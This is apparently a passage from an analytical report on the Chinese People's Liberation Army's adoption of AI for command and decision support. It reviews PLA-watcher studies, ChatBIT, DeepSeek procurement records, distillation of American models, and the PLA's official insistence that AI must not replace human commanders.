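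Another project is closer to the institute's subject but probably comes from the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use language models to summarize intelligence, build knowledge graphs, draft plans and help mark up situation maps. Three of the five authors share names with people whom *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues) lists at the force's engineering university.

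Qiu and colleagues' comparison of methods shows what a language model might add to a design like Zhang and Wang's. Older ways of building a knowledge graph are accurate, need little computing power and are easy to explain, but they require a lot of manual work and new rules for each subject. A language model can extract the facts with much less preparation, but it needs more computing power and produces some repeated or contradictory entries. For planning, it can quickly draft several options that staff would otherwise write by hand, but Qiu and colleagues warn that the plans may contain invented facts or be impractical.

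## How PLA-watchers have read the work

PLA-watchers, the outside analysts who study China's armed forces, have written a lot about Chinese military AI but very little about the institute. Most of their evidence is about the PLA as a whole. Some is about AMS, but often about a part of it other than the institute.

### Engineers and theorists

Joel Wuthnow's 2019 article in *China Brief* names the institute and argues that the merger would matter mainly if it connected technology to doctrine. The people who wrote the PLA's manuals had little or no contact with its engineers, and the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an AMS book, had almost nothing on AI, robotics or big data.

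Suppose engineers write software that can draft a plan in ten minutes, but the staff manual still divides planning among three sections and gives them four hours. The software will save little time until someone rewrites the manual.

Wuthnow relied on Xi Jinping's speeches, Chinese media and conversations with people at AMS. These sources suggested that AMS scholars still worked largely in their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing. Examples of cooperation between institutes were scarce. Wuthnow proposed looking for signs of progress such as institutes moving closer together and papers with authors from more than one institute. New doctrine would be better evidence, but the PLA would probably classify it.

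It is unconfirmed whether the institute's engineers have since published with AMS's theorists. The 2024 data-link paper lists no other institute. The ChatBIT paper involved two AMS bodies, but neither was the institute or the theorists' War Institute.

Wuthnow also cites a 2018 article by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, who thought AMS could become an "incubator" of military technology. Wuthnow agreed but considered the link to doctrine more important. Other units would adopt prototypes from a successful incubator, while successful collaboration between engineers and theorists would change how headquarters plan and train.

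In 2018 state media praised the War Institute for a new laboratory that had developed ways to simulate joint campaigns in computer wargames. Wuthnow doesn't report who did the work. The Systems Engineering Research Institute's simulation specialists may have helped, which would be the cooperation he hoped for, or the theorists may have found their own way to get the technology.

### Doubts in Chinese journals

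Chinese experts have published more doubts about military AI than some American discussions suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA organizations wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics outside the PLA 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

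These writers generally saw AI as a chance to catch up with the US military or overtake it. But they doubted that the PLA could collect and manage the data it needed, build good enough sensors, or keep its communications working in a major war. They also worried about the PLA's technical standards and testing. Many feared that untrustworthy systems could escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces.

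Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, because researchers in China can face professional consequences for openly criticizing the PLA. This is reasonable, though a researcher who recommends better sensors may just want funding to build them. Censorship could bias the sample the other way by removing the harshest criticism. Bresnick also warned that even PLA authors may not know about the PLA's latest systems, or may not be allowed to discuss them.

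Bresnick's study covers the PLA and the defence industry as a whole and doesn't separate out the institute's staff. But the concern about data matches Zhang and Wang's complaint from inside the institute in 2024. Their paper came out after the articles Bresnick read, so it is separate evidence that the problem was real and had lasted.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT came to wide attention abroad in late 2024. Its developers took an early version of Llama, a model Meta had released for download, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They meant it for intelligence work and, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, also planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

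Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, judged that ChatBIT appeared powerful. The model beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one example, when the developers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work correctly and Vicuna got it wrong.

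These results are weak evidence about command. An answer can match most of a reference text and still get the crucial fact wrong, and describing an American laboratory is much easier than deciding where to send a brigade. One would also expect a model with extra training on military material to beat one without it on military questions.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT's developers started with a model already trained on about a trillion tokens, and adapting a model takes far less data than building one. Meta also had a reason to play the project down. But Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and Fortune (2024) noted that it wasn't clear whether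 anyone was using it.

### A history of command without the institute

In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) traces the PLA's command systems from a 1973 pilot project in its missile force to its recent interest in language models. Kania concludes that the PLA learned from American and NATO systems but built more resilience and redundancy into its own. The evidence comes from official speeches, military newspapers, technical papers and company displays.

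Kania doesn't discuss the Systems Engineering Research Institute, and takes examples of AI in command from other organizations. The National University of Defense Technology developed a system called War Skull for wargames. CETC's 28th Research Institute displayed a joint command system at a 2024 airshow and advertised it as an intelligent assistant to commanders. The omission is only weak evidence against treating the Systems Engineering Research Institute as the centre of Chinese command research, because military institutes publish less than universities and companies.

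Kania thinks Chinese experimentation almost certainly goes well beyond what the public can see. That is probably true of secret projects, but public displays can also overstate the work, because companies at airshows are there to sell their products.

The study also covers a worry within the PLA about the "cocoon room effect", in which software learns what a user looks at and supplies more of the same. A commander who keeps checking the northern coast, for example, might see more and more reports from there and miss a landing in the south.

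### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are closer to practice than journal articles because they show what military buyers want. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that specified models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These were a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Reuters, in a report that BusinessWorld carried, found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but couldn't verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau's think tank, the Jamestown Foundation, had seen.

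Cheung and Lau found both supporters and sceptics of DeepSeek within the PLA. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claimed that its design could cut the energy used in training by about 40 percent compared with GPT-4-class models. Experts at an army artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small unmanned vehicles and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators had tested the models on samples too small to give reliable results.

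CSET's second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), started with a much larger set of documents. The PLA published more than 9,000 of these AI-related requests for proposals, or public invitations to bid for work, in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found them with keyword searches and language models, and translated them with a language model. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

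Many buyers wanted decision support. One asked for software to predict the course of certain events from records of when, where and how they happened. At least one wanted to help commanders plan responses to major events in China and abroad. Another sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees AI decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

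Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. They didn't count requests by military task, because many covered several tasks and others were too vague, so there is no figure for decision support alone. They also left out references to individual requests, which were sensitive and no longer online, so readers can't check whether the institute issued any of them.

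Contract awards are a step closer to use, although an award shows only that a buyer picked a supplier, and the product may still have failed. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organizations, nearly four-fifths of which (all but 338) won only one, which is consistent with an army trying many small projects.

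### American models and Chinese servers

In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of Jamestown had analysed over 60 papers, and Reuters verified the academic literature and added about two dozen military cases. Many of the researchers had used distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

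The full story, carried by MyJoyOnline, includes an example from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries. The Chinese model could then do the same job entirely within military networks.

The Reuters story mentions one AMS study, published in 2026, in which researchers used distillation to run a target-recognition model on field hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters doesn't name the institute within AMS or say that the larger model was American. Distillation is a common way to shrink any model, so the researchers may not have used an American one. Recognizing a target is also a much narrower task than helping a commander decide what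 to do about it.

Cheung believes these researchers want to copy the reasoning of Western models as well as their answers, which is harder but would be more useful for tactical decisions. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers only selected abilities and leaves the smaller model less capable than the teacher model.

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, mostly about American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The committees drew on company documents, classified briefings and government research. They also examined PLA purchasing records, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes.

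In October 2024 a military buyer wanted to run models from the Chinese company Zhipu on an office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. In May it asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese model families on an internal network with no internet access.

The January notice is the closest of these to the institute's field, but Prokerala doesn't identify the buyer. Development servers are also needed early in a project, when the software may not exist yet. The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

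Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Whether any government has sanctioned the Systems Engineering Research Institute by name is unconfirmed. A check would have to cover all the institute's names. Sanctions on AMS or another of its institutes wouldn't settle the question unless their terms also covered this one.

### Capability or ambition

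PLA-watchers mostly agree about what these documents contain. They disagree about how far a paper or a request is from a system that works.

The case for capability is stronger in 2026 than it was when ChatBIT appeared. A military unit can now download a good Chinese model, run it on its own servers and connect it to its own files, instead of building a model or making do with a weak one. The House committees cite an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Pineau's objection to ChatBIT's small dataset has little force against models like that. Papers, requests and contract awards also support the case for capability, and secret projects may well be more advanced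 than public ones.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the PLA has effective AI for command. A headquarters would have to supply the model with current and consistent data, which the PLA's own researchers say is a problem. A better model would not fix data problems such as two services storing a ship's identity in different formats. The headquarters would also need to test the model's plans under realistic wartime conditions. The small budgets and short deadlines are consistent with a military that is still finding out what works.

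The PLA's progress with AI probably varies by task. It could plausibly be summarizing documents on an office network already, since that requires little more than a model, servers and some security work. Planning a joint operation requires reliable data from several services and much harder testing, and the public documents are better evidence that the PLA wants to do this than that it can. The institute's data-link design is part of the preparatory work.

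### AI and the authority of commanders

The PLA's official position is that AI must not replace commanders. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes a New Year's Eve article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, as saying that AI should work by "enhancing rather than replacing human agency". The article argued that human commanders can respond creatively and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI is limited by its algorithms.

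Some PLA authors expect AI's role to grow in phases. An article from NDU Press (2025), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes a first phase in which a language model learns from many ancient wars and a commander asks it about similar cases. Chinese researchers have gone further in simulations. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* on a virtual commander that leads simulated wars at China's National Defence University, which is separate from AMS. Its creators confine it to the laboratory.

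The PLA also has a reason to rely on AI more heavily than its official position suggests. An article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), an American think tank, argues that China has turned to AI and wargames as a substitute for combat experience.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks purges have put the official position that AI can't replace commanders under strain. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the PLA's last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. In Lim's view, the purges show that Xi distrusts human commanders, and the turn to AI shows a hope that machines can compensate for them.

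Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for key terms. The number of articles explicitly stating that human commanders have final authority over AI grew 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the newspaper's AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, from 967 articles to 2,513. The rate of such statements therefore rose from about 47 to 61 per thousand AI articles. This suggests that the PLA has become somewhat more insistent on human authority, but most of the increase comes from the growth in AI coverage.

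Lim accepts that an official newspaper can't reveal what officers privately believe. It also can't show how a headquarters uses its software. The investigations show a loss of experience at the top, but they are only indirect evidence that AI is filling the gap, since the PLA could also fill it by promoting and training new commanders.

The principle may also give less protection than it seems to. PLA Daily's writers stress that only a human can bear responsibility for a decision in war, but an inexperienced commander can bear it and still approve the software's first suggestion because nothing looks wrong with it. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of Lim's essay adds that political pressure distorts the data the PLA's AI depends on. If units exaggerate their readiness to please their superiors, the software will plan with forces that aren't available, and only an experienced commander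 would notice.
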